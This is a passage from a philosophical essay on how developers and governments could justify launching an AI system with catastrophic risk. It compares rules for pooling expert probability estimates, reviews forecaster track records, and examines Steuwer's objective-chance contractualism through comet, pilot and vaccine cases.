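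Harford also doubts that a correct number would be enough. A big maker of mainframe computers once forecast world demand for computing power in detail, but didn't think seriously about whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles.

Some people still defend using probabilities. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that stated probabilities let us hold forecasters accountable for their claims about AI progress. Governments also act on estimates for events with few precedents. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. But terrorist attacks have happened many times, and we can know what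 a disaster would cost without knowing how likely it is.

### Choosing without a number

The developer still has to decide whether to launch. If it launches while saying that nobody can know q, it acts as though q were below the 20% threshold of the person with 40 years left. A government that stops the launch acts as though q were above that threshold, even if it also declines to state a number.

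A person can act without having a credence. Burri cites the philosopher Hugh Mellor, who pointed out that forcing someone to choose betting odds presupposes that they have credences and doesn't prove it. A developer, for example, might launch because its investors expect it to. But the person exposed to the risk can still ask why anyone should think that q is low enough, and "nobody can know" is no better a reason for launching than for stopping.

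Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would help across a range of risk estimates, even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restricting AI development and think restrictions would probably increase existential risk. A reader replied in a comment on their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that a good policy should also help if the risk is high.

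Narayanan and Kapoor answer a version of this objection by placing the burden of proof on anyone who wants to limit freedom. This answer works less well when the question is what can be justified to each person. A government that halts a project acts on a controversial belief about q, but so does a company that exposes everyone to the project's risks, and the people exposed have at least as much at stake as the company. Narayanan and Kapoor direct their argument only at public policy and allow that forecasts may help companies with private decisions, but launching a system that might kill everyone is not a private decision.

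The lack of a precise probability matters only for people whose threshold lies inside the range the evidence supports. If that range is 0.1% to 25%, the person with 40 years left is one of them.

Smith describes a doctor, Harry, who faces a similar problem. Harry's patient Renee has a tremor, and he can do nothing or try one of two treatments. He can't estimate the probability of any outcome, but he knows that at worst, doing nothing would leave Renee without the use of a foot, while either treatment could leave her without the use of a hand, which is much worse. A reliable colleague tells him only that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value. Smith thinks a conscientious doctor would do nothing anyway. Harry would then knowingly choose an option that is wrong by Zimmerman's standard, just as Jill knowingly chose a drug that wasn't the best.

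Zimmerman originally answered that Harry ought to do whatever is best on the evidence, even if Harry cannot work out what that is. Zimmerman called this answer "admittedly unhelpful". According to a review of Zimmerman's later book *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, Smith's challenge led Zimmerman to revise the view significantly.

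## Using a combined expert estimate

Harry had one reliable colleague to consult. A developer or regulator who can't work out what the evidence supports can consult several experts and use their combined estimate for q. No single optimist would then determine q, and nobody would have to trust one company's reading of the evidence. But different rules for combining the estimates can give very different answers.

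### Three pooling rules

The simplest way to combine the experts' estimates is to use the median, or middle estimate. If five experts put the risk of catastrophe from a project at 0.4%, 3%, 10%, 25% and 95%, the median is 10%.

A *linear pool* is a weighted average. If the experts' estimates are p₁ to pₙ and their weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1, then

q = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

With equal weights this is the ordinary mean, 26.7%.

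A *geometric pool* works with odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 25% corresponds to odds of 1/3. The rule multiplies the experts' odds together and takes the nth root,

o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n),

and then converts the result back into a probability, q = o/(1 + o). The five odds are about 0.0040, 0.031, 0.11, 0.33 and 19. The fifth root of their product is about 0.154, so q is 13.4%.

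The person with 40 years left has a break-even probability of 20%. Whether the project benefits this person depends on how the same expert opinions are combined. The person gains 5 years in expectation under the median and 3.3 years under the geometric pool, but loses 3.3 years under the mean.

Small changes to the panel matter as much as the rule:

| Estimates pooled | Median | Mean | Geometric pool |
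|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 10% | 26.7% | 13.4% |
| Without the 95% | 6.5% | 9.6% | 4.4% |
| Without the 0.4% | 17.5% | 33.3% | 27.8% |
| With 99.99% in place of 95% | 10% | 27.7% | 35.1% |

The expert at 95% contributes 19 of the mean's 26.7 percentage points, so without that expert the mean falls well below the threshold. The geometric pool is more sensitive to how close an estimate is to 0% or 100%. If that expert's estimate rises to Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99%, the mean hardly changes, but the geometric pool rises from 13.4% to 35.1%. An expert who says exactly 0% makes the geometric pool zero, as long as nobody else says 100%. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are, even in cases where one might want it to.

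The mean makes sense if we think exactly one of the five experts has the right model of the world and have no idea which, because each estimate then has a one in five chance of being the right one. The geometric pool fits the assumption that there is a true probability and each expert measures its log-odds with a random error that averages out to zero. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) describes this assumption before criticising it.

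An estimate's error can be measured as its squared distance from the truth, which is 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling* (2024), a survey of rules for combining estimates, report that the mean's error is always smaller than the experts' average error, unless all the experts agree. In our example, if the catastrophe happens, the experts' average error is 0.66 and the mean's is 0.54. The median's is 0.81 and the geometric pool's is 0.75, so both do worse than an expert picked at random would on average. If there is no catastrophe, though, both do better than the mean.

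### Merging categories and learning from evidence

Suppose two experts both put the total risk at 22%. One thinks 18 points come from people misusing AI and 4 from AI escaping control, and the other reverses these figures. A linear pool gives 22% whether we pool the totals or pool each cause separately and add the results. A geometric pool over the three outcomes (misuse, loss of control and no catastrophe) gives a total risk of 17.9%. Both experts think the project is bad for the person with 40 years left, but the geometric pool implies that it is good.

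Elkin and Pettigrew illustrate this feature of geometric pooling with weather forecasts. They also cite a theorem that only linear pools meet two conditions together. The first is that when all the experts give something the same probability, the pooled probability is the same too. The second is that the pooled probability of something depends only on the experts' probabilities for that same thing. The median has a different problem, which is that the medians for separate causes may not add up to the median total. If three experts each attribute a 12% risk entirely to a different cause, the median for every cause is zero, although the median total is 12%.

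With linear pooling, the result can depend on whether we update on new evidence before or after averaging. Suppose our five experts learn that a system has passed a safety test, and they all agree that a safe system was twice as likely to pass as a catastrophic one. Each expert should then halve the odds of catastrophe. If they update first and we average afterwards, the mean is 22.3%. If we average first and update the average, it is 15.4%. So whether the project is good for the person with 40 years left depends on which step we do first. The geometric pool gives 7.2% in either order, and this independence from order is called external Bayesianity.

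Elkin and Pettigrew think this may not be a serious fault in linear pooling, because the weights should change when the evidence comes in. They imagine two equally expert racegoers who don't yet know the result of a race. One is confident that a particular horse won, and the other doubts it. When they learn that it did win, the first should get more weight. In our case, the expert at 95% gave the good test result a lower probability than anyone else. If we reduce that expert's weight in proportion, from 20% to about 12%, and adjust the others in the same way, averaging after the update also gives 15.4%.

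*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites a result that no formula for combining estimates, except one that copies a single expert, can stay consistent both when categories are merged and when new evidence arrives. It also mentions a reply from the statisticians Dennis Lindley, Christian Genest and James Zidek that an aggregate isn't any individual's belief, so it needn't behave like one. That reply is reasonable if the aggregate only summarises opinion, but less comforting if people use it to decide whether eight billion people may be exposed to a risk.

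*Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) argues that the consistency of linear pooling under merged categories also has a drawback. In its example, Mr. X asks two professors where Richard Nixon lives and whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. A professor who took the extraterrestrial possibility seriously would also lose X's trust about where Nixon lives, but a linear pool with fixed weights can't use that information. Someone assembling a panel on AI risk might likewise want to know what else its members believe.

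### Double counting and pushing towards the extremes

Elkin and Pettigrew use a case from the philosopher David Christensen to explain why a combined estimate might need to fall outside the range of the individual estimates. A doctor is 97% confident that a dose is right and then learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident. It seems the doctor should become more confident, but every average of the two figures is below 97%.

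How to combine expert estimates depends on whether the experts have the same evidence. Suppose two safety testers both start with a 5% estimate of the risk, or odds of 1/19. Each runs a separate test whose result triples the odds, so each reports 13.6%. If the tests are independent, together they multiply the odds by nine, which raises the risk to 32%. This is well above the 20% threshold, although each tester's own estimate is below it. But if both testers have instead read the same test report, the correct estimate is 13.6%, because getting to 32% would require counting the report twice.

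*Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) credits Franz Dietrich and Christian List with showing that shared information favours geometric pooling and private information favours multiplicative pooling, which multiplies the experts' odds without taking a root. Elkin and Pettigrew compare the two methods using an example in which two people watch a biased coin. One sees 20 heads in 100 tosses and the other sees 80 in 200. A geometric pool treats this as 50 heads in 150 tosses, which discards half the evidence. A multiplicative pool uses all 300 tosses but counts their shared starting opinion twice. Elkin and Pettigrew point out that asking experts for their evidence can be easier than trying to recover it from their probabilities.

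When nobody can do that, a common correction is *extremizing*, which moves the pooled estimate towards 0% or 100%. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, argue that an average of different forecasts needs this correction because it doesn't behave like a forecast based on the forecasters' combined information. In the 2014 model, Satopää and colleagues compare the average with the forecast of an imaginary oracle who knows everything the experts know between them. The average typically has to move further when the experts' information overlaps less and when they know more in total. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested an extremizing rule on forecasts of world events from over 1,300 experts, and it beat the simple average and the median.

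For AI catastrophe, the difficulty is knowing which way to push. The correction should move the pool away from the probability the experts started with, before they gathered their separate evidence. The 2014 model sets this at 50% and allows for other values, such as the rate at which similar events have happened. If b is the starting odds and o the pooled odds, a simple version of the correction is

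new odds = b × (o/b)^a,

where a is greater than 1. With a = 2 and a 50% starting point, our geometric pool of 13.4% falls to 2.3%. But the two reference classes discussed earlier, new technologies and mammals that met humans, suggested starting points of about 1% and 70%. From 1%, the same correction raises the pool to 70%, and from 70% it lowers the pool to 1%.

Extremizing is therefore justified when experts hold different evidence, roughly agree on a starting point, and have answered enough similar questions to show how much to extremize. Forecasts of elections and wars can meet these conditions. The two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration shared arguments for eight weeks and still disagreed, so most of the gap between them probably didn't come from evidence that only one side had.

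### How accurate forecasters have been

The 2022 tournament is the most direct check on people who have forecast extinction from AI. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well on its near-term questions. Both groups underestimated AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. On four measures of that progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. AI achieved one of these outcomes, gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, in July 2025. Superforecasters had given it a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%.

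Pooling the forecasts improved accuracy, with the median about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants. However, individuals did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend, and even the median did not beat the trend algorithm.

Forecasts since then have also often underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey on the length of software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. Experts and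 superforecasters gave medians of about three and a half hours, and a model passed three hours before the survey closed. Forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* got several benchmarks nearly right, but expected three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion in annualised revenue, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Pooled forecasts do well across a much broader set of questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. We don't yet know how quickly that skill fades on less traditional ones.

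It is hard to apply any of this to an event that has never happened. The tournament's organisers found correlations close to zero between forecasters' near-term accuracy and their estimates of existential risk. The results therefore give us no reason to weight the AI experts' 3% estimate for extinction above the superforecasters' 0.38%, or the reverse.

People who underestimated AI progress may also have underestimated the danger. The expert panel's median probabilities of a catastrophe by 2100 are 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. Someone who accepts both figures and raises the probability of rapid progress from 25% to 75% should double their total from 4% to 8%, but even certainty about rapid progress would raise it only to 10%. An estimate above 20% would require believing that the panel underestimated the danger of rapid progress, and benchmark scores provide little evidence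 about that.

### Choosing the experts

Combining estimates limits how far one self-serving expert can shift the result. If a developer on the panel believes the risk is 5% but reports 0.4%, the mean falls from 27.6% to 26.7% and the median stays at 10%. The geometric pool gives less protection, since it falls from 20.5% to 13.4%, which is below the threshold. So of the three, the median is the safest against a single expert who overstates or understates the risk.

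None of the rules prevents whoever chooses the experts from skewing the result. In the table above, the geometric pool ranges from 4.4% to 27.8% depending on which expert is left out. A developer could honestly report every estimate it collected and still get the answer it wanted by choosing whom to ask.

Even a well-meaning organiser can get a skewed estimate, because people's views of the risk can affect their choice of career. Suppose half of those who understand AI think the risk is 2% and the other half think it is 20%. If 80% of the first group take jobs building AI and only 20% of the second do, the mean estimate is 5.6% among AI developers but 11% among everyone who understands AI. A survey of safety researchers could be skewed the other way. The forecasters in Epoch AI's survey came mainly through a newsletter and social media posts about AI. Three-quarters of them gave more than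 a 10% chance that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction.

Some evidence suggests that experts differ from other people in outlook. In the spring 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 42.0% of the public. Knowledge might explain the difference, or enthusiasts might be more likely to become experts. But career choice can't fully explain these positive views, because superforecasters, who mostly don't build AI, were the most positive at 69.8%.

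When questions resolve, we can score the forecasters and leave the weaker ones out of a combined estimate. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared teams of AI forecasting programs with ten professional forecasters. A team of the ten best programs scored 0.26 points below the professionals, a difference that could easily be chance, while a team of all 274 programs scored 12.08 points below them. Nobody can select forecasters of extinction this way, and using AI forecasters doesn't avoid the problem. Tetlock's AI-run forecasting project, which Harford discusses, pools the forecasts of several frontier models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). But models trained on much the same text may share mistakes.

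A fairer method would settle the panel's membership and the pooling rule before anyone gives an estimate, and the panel would include knowledgeable people who have chosen not to work in AI. The affected people would then have less reason to suspect that the developer had picked its own answer, though they could still think the panel was wrong.

### A number that no expert accepts

None of the five experts believes that the risk is 26.7% or 13.4%. If the developer justifies its launch with the geometric pool, it relies on a number that every expert it consulted rejects.

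A combined estimate can be reasonable for someone who can't tell which expert is right, even if every expert would reject it. If a coin lies under a cup and only your friends have looked, each of them would reject a 50% probability of heads. But if they contradict each other and you have no idea whom to trust, 50% is the right probability for you. A combined estimate is less suitable for a developer that has examined the evidence and formed its own opinion.

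Elkin and Pettigrew suggest a test that they say has a "contractualist flavor". A group opinion is legitimate if the group's members have no reason to complain about it. They have a reason if there is another number that every member expects to be more accurate. In general, only linear pools, which are weighted averages of the members' estimates, pass. For a single yes-or-no question, however, any number between the lowest and highest estimates is a weighted average with some set of weights, so the test rules out nothing between 0.4% and 95%. They also consider choosing the number closest overall to the members' opinions, but one standard measure of distance gives the mean and another gives the geometric pool.

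More importantly, these are the experts' complaints about how someone has represented their views. The person with 40 years left objects that the project might kill them, and an aggregate that every expert was happy with could still put that risk far too low.

Another reason to doubt that an aggregate can set anyone's prospects by itself is that it can change when nothing relevant has changed. If the expert at 0.4% brings in two colleagues who know nothing more and repeat the estimate, the mean of the seven estimates is 19.2%, just under the threshold. If the mean set this person's prospects, adding those colleagues would turn a bad project into a good one. Excluding them because they add no new evidence already treats the aggregate as a guide to what the evidence supports, and corrects it where it is misleading. Weighting experts by their track records or adjusting for shared information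 does the same.

A defender could insist on the fixed panel described above and treat its result as binding, much as Bostrom and colleagues would have developers obey a vote. That may be a good way to decide who can launch what, but the panel's figure can bind the developer and still be wrong about the person's chances. A jury's verdict can similarly allow a court to punish someone who didn't commit the crime.

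An aggregate is stronger evidence when the experts behind it have seen the relevant tests, reason partly independently and have nothing to gain from the result. If they are guessing from public reports, one independent evaluator with full access might deserve more weight than all of them. When experts disagree as widely as these five, reporting only 13.4% hides their disagreement, which is part of the evidence and a reason to consider keeping the whole range.

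## Using objective chances

The person with 40 years left might care less about what a panel of experts believes than about how dangerous the project really is. An objective chance is a fact about the world, so nobody can lower it by inviting different experts. Steuwer's objective ex ante contractualism uses objective chances, rather than anyone's credences, to discount each person's complaint by how improbable the harm is.

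### Four ways to stop a comet

The view is easiest to understand through four cases, three of which come from the philosopher Michael Otsuka. A comet is bringing a pathogen that will kill millions of people unless the US government acts. One way of stopping it would release a hazard over Florida and cost a man named Bob Johnson a leg. The alternative would spare Bob but endanger the forty million residents of California, in a way that differs from case to case:

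- **Dust:** A cloud of dust will kill the one Californian who has a certain genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that is.
- **Wheel:** The roulette wheel in the sky, described earlier, will kill exactly one Californian.
- **Guns:** A gun points at each Californian. Each gun has a one in forty million chance of firing, independently of the others.
- **Gas:** The gas described earlier has a one in forty million chance of killing every Californian. Steuwer added this case to Otsuka's three.

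The wheel, the guns and the gas are indeterministic, meaning that nothing in the world beforehand settles what they will do.

| Case | Risk to each named resident | Probability that someone dies | Expected deaths | Is a particular person already certain to die? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | 1 in 40 million | 100% | 1 | yes |
| Wheel | 1 in 40 million | 100% | 1 | no |
| Guns | 1 in 40 million | 63% | 1 | no |
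| Gas | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million | 1 | no |

(In Guns, there is also a 26% chance that at least two people die and an 8% chance that at least three do.)

If we discounted complaints by the risk to each named resident, we would have to treat all four cases alike. Each Californian would have only a forty-millionth of a complaint against death, so Bob's complaint about his leg would outweigh any of theirs in every case. Steuwer thinks this is wrong in Dust, where one Californian already has the genetic predisposition when the government decides. "The Californian with the genetic predisposition" therefore refers to the same person whatever happens next, and Steuwer calls such a description a rigid designator. That person has a 100% chance of dying if the government releases the dust, so their complaint against death is not discounted and outweighs Bob's.

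Nobody in Wheel has a complaint like that. "The Californian whom the ball hits" would refer to one person if the ball fell in San Diego and another if it fell in Fresno. Before the wheel spins, no particular person is certain to die, and each of forty million people has a tiny chance of dying. Steuwer concludes that the government may spin the wheel to save Bob's leg, and may use the guns or the gas for the same reason.

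Otsuka disagrees about Wheel, and many people will too, because someone is sure to die so that Bob can keep his leg. Steuwer replies that no Californian would have been allowed to avoid such a small risk by letting Bob lose his leg. If Bob needed an ambulance, each of them would have to call one, even if it had a one in four million chance of skidding and killing the caller. Someone who wouldn't have been allowed to put their own safety first can't complain that the government didn't do it for them. Steuwer accepts that the government would be allowed to spin a wheel that kills ten people, but concedes that with enough expected deaths we might have to depart from contractualism.

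### Luckless and doomed victims

The victim in Wheel is *luckless*, because they had an excellent chance of surviving, while the victim in Dust is *doomed*. Steuwer bases the moral importance of this difference on John Broome's work on fairness. Someone who misses out on a scarce good has grounds for complaint, and stronger grounds if they never had a chance of getting it. Steuwer thinks the same is true of harms.

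Anatol Rapoport gives an example, whose truth he could not vouch for, about an Allied air base in the South Pacific during the Second World War. Pilots there had a one in four chance of surviving their missions. Under an alternative plan, half of the pilots would fly with more bombs and too little fuel to return, and the other half would not have to fly. Out of every hundred pilots, about 75 would die under the existing plan and 50 under the alternative. The base still rejected the alternative, and Steuwer thinks it was right to, because the plan would have doomed half the pilots.

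Steuwer finds the plan repugnant even if no pilot takes off knowing that they will die. He imagines a version in which every pilot takes off and nobody, including the commanders, knows which planes are carrying bombs. Each pilot's credence in dying is then 50% instead of 75%, but half of them are already certain to die.

A defender of the plan could point out that a random draw gives every pilot a 50% chance at the start. Steuwer replies with Frick's Decomposition Test, which requires each separate act to be justifiable to everyone. Holding the draw may pass, but sending out the pilots who lost it fails. The same test rules out picking people at random for dangerous medical experiments.

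The pilots' case may not support Steuwer. If the pilots reject the plan, about 25 more in every hundred die, so a pilot who only wanted to survive would vote for it. In the version where nobody knows who has the bombs, it is hard to see why a pilot should accept worse odds of survival to avoid being doomed.

By the same distinction, if a vaccine kills one person in four million through a random mutation, its victims are luckless, but if it kills people who have a particular gene, they are doomed. Steuwer accepts the surprising implication that two vaccines with the same death rate could differ in whether they are justifiable to everyone.

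### Whether ignorance should count

Frick would treat the person in Dust differently. According to Rüger, Frick thinks it makes no moral difference whether a risk reflects objective chance or only our ignorance, but it does matter whether we can identify the victims. If we can name a thousand children for whom a vaccine will certainly fail, each has an undiscounted complaint. But if finding out who they are would be too expensive, we can tell every child that the vaccine is very likely to help them, given what we could reasonably be expected to learn. On this reasoning, the government may release the dust and save Bob's leg.

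Steuwer objects that this confuses being justifiable with being able to deliver a justification. Suppose the president apologises to Charlotte Williams of Santa Barbara, explaining that other people's complaints outweighed hers. The president could give the same speech to "the Californian with the genetic predisposition, whoever he or she may be". Both speeches are addressed to one particular person, and Charlotte's name and where she lives don't matter morally. Contractualists already count complaints that nobody has raised, so it would be odd to ignore one because we don't know whose it is. But a speech to whoever the ball will hit isn't addressed to any particular person before the ball falls.

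Rüger gives an example that also counts against Frick. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. He will either fire at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or fire at the other 25 boxes, whose heavy glass will stop the bullets but shatter, disfiguring the hostages inside. Full health is worth 10, disfigurement 9.5 and death 0. If we can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists will save her, since nobody else's complaint is nearly as strong.

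Suppose the boxes are opaque. Each hostage can expect 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62, if the villain fires at the ordinary box, but only about 9.52 if he fires at the others. On Frick's view, we should therefore let him kill whoever is in the ordinary box. Rüger can't see why painting the boxes should make this permissible. Suikkanen similarly objects that ex ante views in general give moral weight to irrelevant information about people's identities.

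Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve make a related argument about consent. Suppose a medicine will restore Adam's sight and leave Bill badly impaired, but each boy's guardian knows only that his child has an even chance of the better result, and both accept the medicine. A benefactor who knows which boy will benefit can't justify the medicine to Bill by citing his guardian's acceptance, because the guardian would have refused if he had known what she knew. She also can't cite it if she doesn't know but could easily have found out. They think the justification should depend on what fully informed guardians would say.

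Steuwer accepts this for facts that already hold, such as who has a gene. But nobody can know in advance where an indeterministic ball will fall. If everyone would accept that gamble while knowing everything there is to know about themselves, their acceptance doesn't depend on ignorance of such facts. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve apply their argument to future outcomes too, although they mention that objective chances might contribute more to fairness than merely subjective ones.

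Ignorance creates a further problem for anyone who calculates prospects from credences. In *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, Mahtani imagines a doctor, Penelope, who is expecting two equally ill patients, Alice and Belinda. She has one dose of medicine. A full dose gives a patient a well-being of 10, half a dose 4 and no dose 0. The receptionist tells her Ms Smith has arrived and Ms Jones will be late. Penelope knows these are her two patients but has no idea which is Alice and which is Belinda. She can give the whole dose to the first patient to arrive or split it between them.

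| Policy | Alice | Belinda | Ms Smith | Ms Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dose to the first to arrive | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Split the dose | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Giving the whole dose to the first arrival improves both patients' prospects if Penelope thinks of them as Alice and Belinda, but it is much worse for one of them if she thinks of them as Ms Smith and Ms Jones. Both pairs of names correctly describe the same two people.

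Objective chances appear to solve this problem. If Alice is in fact Ms Smith, her chance of getting the whole dose is 100% whatever Penelope calls her. For a variation of the case, Steuwer concludes that the doctor should think of her patients in the way that reveals the conflict between them, because she knows the conflict exists.

Mahtani opposes giving any set of descriptions priority, because choosing one is a moral choice. Allowing only rigid designators doesn't help either. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" always refer to the same man, but someone can still think they might refer to different men. Mahtani suggests that an act gives everyone better prospects only if it does so under every way of describing the people involved. Giving the whole dose to the first patient fails this test.

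### A shared catastrophe that is already settled

Steuwer doesn't discuss AI, but we can make Gas more like the AI case with one change. Suppose the chemical make-up of the gas already determines whether it will turn toxic in California. Nobody knows its make-up, and the evidence supports a credence of one in forty million that it is the deadly kind. Every Californian's objective chance of dying is then either 0 or 1.

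This doesn't turn Gas into Dust, where the victim's complaint is undiscounted. In Dust, we know that somebody is doomed, whereas in Gas we are almost certain that nobody is, however we describe the people at risk. Charlotte Williams, the oldest Californian and the Californian with the genetic predisposition will either all live or all die, so we should have the same tiny credence that each of them is doomed. The description "the first person whom the gas will kill" can't show that someone has an undiscounted complaint, because it may not describe anyone.

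Whether an AI launch leads to catastrophe could be settled in this way beforehand. For example, a training method might always produce systems that turn on people once they are powerful enough, or it might never do so, and nobody has yet found out which. A catastrophe could also depend on chance events after the launch, such as a technician's slip. Suppose two projects each offer the person with 40 years left 50 years if they succeed. The first has a known 10% chance of catastrophe. For the second, the evidence supports a 10% credence that catastrophe is certain and 90% that it is impossible.

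The philosopher David Lewis proposed a rule that connects credences with chances. According to the Principal Principle, which Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, sets out, someone who is sure that an event has a chance of x should have a credence of x that it will happen. The rule doesn't apply to someone with more direct evidence of the outcome, such as a witness's report of how a coin landed. In symbols, if C is a reasonable initial credence function, X is the proposition that A's chance is x, and E is any evidence of the permitted kind, then

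C(A | X and E) = x.

The principle also covers chances we don't know. In Lewis's example, you have a credence of 27% that a coin's chance of heads is 50%, a credence of 22% that it is 35%, and a credence of 51% that it is 80%. Your credence in heads should then be the average of these chances, weighted by your credence in each:

(0.27 × 0.5) + (0.22 × 0.35) + (0.51 × 0.8) ≈ 62%.

This average is the *expected chance*. For the second AI project, it is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0, or 10%, the same as for the first. Both projects give the person an expected 45 years.

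Comparing complaints doesn't distinguish the two projects either. If the second project is sure to end in catastrophe, everyone like this person has an undiscounted complaint of 40 years against it. If it is sure to succeed, they all have an undiscounted complaint of 10 years against stopping it. Weighting these by the developer's credences gives 4 years against the project and 9 against stopping it, the same as for the first project. Counting a possible 40-year complaint in full, however unlikely it is, would forbid giving children ordinary medicines, since any child might have an undiscovered fatal allergy.

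Being doomed also seems unlikely to strengthen people's complaints when everyone shares the same fate. Broome's point was about a good that some people receive and others never had a chance of receiving. The doomed pilots could likewise complain that their colleagues would live. If an AI system kills everyone, nobody has been singled out, whether or not the deaths were settled beforehand.

The two projects do differ in how much a test could help. If the outcome is already settled, a flawless test could reveal it. The developer would then launch only a safe system, and the person could expect

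0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 40 = 49 years,

which is 4 more than without the test. No test of the first system could predict an indeterministic accident, so the case for testing before launch is stronger for the second.

Repeated launches also affect the two risks differently. Suppose the benefits depend on running three copies of the same design, one after another. If the design is either always fatal or always harmless, surviving the first launch shows that it is harmless, and the total risk stays at 10%. If each launch carries an independent 10% chance of catastrophe, the total risk is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The person's break-even probability is 20%, so the project is worthwhile for them only in the first case, even though the first launch carries a 10% risk in both.

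Finally, a risk can start out as a matter of chance and be settled later. In Lewis's example, someone exploring a labyrinth tosses a coin at every fork. At 11:00, the explorer may have a 42% chance of reaching the centre by noon. The chance falls to 26% after some wrong turns and rises to 78% after some lucky ones. Once the explorer reaches the centre, the chance is 100% from then on. Similarly, training an AI system might begin with a 10% chance of producing a fatal one and end with a system that is definitely fatal or definitely safe. By the Decomposition Test, the launch needs its own justification, so the developer can't rely on the odds from before training if there is newer evidence about the system.

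### Determinism

If the laws of physics and the past together determine everything that will happen, every chance seems to be 0 or 1. Nobody would be luckless, since everyone who dies in an accident would have been doomed all along. This would be a serious problem for Steuwer's view, because ordinary driving would be like Dust and the view would forbid it, as the ex post view seems to.

Rüger doubts that objective chances exist at the physical level, and thinks this makes a moral theory that depends on them less attractive. Lewis thinks it reasonable to treat even a coin toss as a genuine chance process, because air resistance depends partly on chemical bonds that form and break by chance.

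Steuwer gives a different reply, arguing that chances can exist even if physics is deterministic. A coin might land heads if flipped with a force between 0.18345 and 0.18348 newtons, tails with a force between 0.18349 and 0.18352, and heads again just above that. No one can choose to flip it with such an exact force. People can only choose to flip the coin, and no facts at the level of people, coins and hands settle how it will land. Steuwer calls this the agential level and argues that it is the right one for morality, because morality is about the choices that agents can make.

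Steuwer adds that sciences other than fundamental physics use probabilities to explain things. Ice melts in water because of a probabilistic process, and our ignorance can't make it melt. The reply also preserves the difference between chance and credence. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads before it is tossed, but once it has landed under someone's hand, 50% is only a credence that it landed heads.

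This is a reasonable account of coins, but it is less clear how to apply it to AI. A trained system consists largely of billions of numbers, all of which exist before anyone decides to launch it. If these numbers belong to the agential level, they may already settle whether the system will kill everyone, but if they are more like the exact force on a coin, the outcome may still be a matter of chance. Steuwer treats a gene in Dust as settling who will die, even though genes are also too small to see. One reason to distinguish the gene from the force on a coin is that doctors can test for the gene and act on the result. By that standard, though, a new way of testing AI systems could change a catastrophe from a matter of chance to a settled outcome, even if the systems themselves stayed the same.

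We don't need to resolve this to evaluate a single launch, since both kinds of 10% give the person 45 years. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, similarly argues about preventive health policy that ex ante contractualism fits our intuitions in many cases however we interpret probability. Determinism matters more when we know that some people will die and others will not, as in Dust, Wheel and the pilots' case.

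### Acting on a chance that nobody knows

The other main objection is that nobody can discount a complaint by an unknown chance. A table of radioactive half-lives gives the chance that an atom will decay, but no such table exists for AI catastrophe. If the true chance set people's prospects regardless of the evidence, a developer might have to stop a project that every available test had cleared. Jill, the doctor in Jackson's example, would have to prescribe the complete cure even though she can't identify it.

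Steuwer avoids this result by tying contractualism to the evidence. A purely fact-based standard can't guide anyone's choices, so we should judge an act by the chances the evidence supports. For example, we may not know whether a vaccine's side effects come from mutations or from genes, but we often have some evidence about which is more likely.

That makes the view usable, but for a shared risk it also makes it hard to distinguish from using evidential probability. Suppose there are two theories about a new AI system. On one, the chance of catastrophe is 1%, and on the other it is 90%. If the evidence supports an 85% credence in the first theory and a 15% credence in the second, the expected chance is

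0.85 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.9 ≈ 14%.

This is the evidential probability of catastrophe. It is below 20%, so the project looks good for the person with 40 years left, although it would look terrible to anyone who knew the second theory was true.

A defender of objective chances could say that the 14% is only an estimate, and that the person's real prospects depend on whether the chance is 1% or 90%. This objection has some merit, because if the second theory is true, the developer has put people in much more danger than it thought, even if it made no mistake with the evidence. Further research should also try to discover the true chance, but the developer can't use it to decide whether to launch today.

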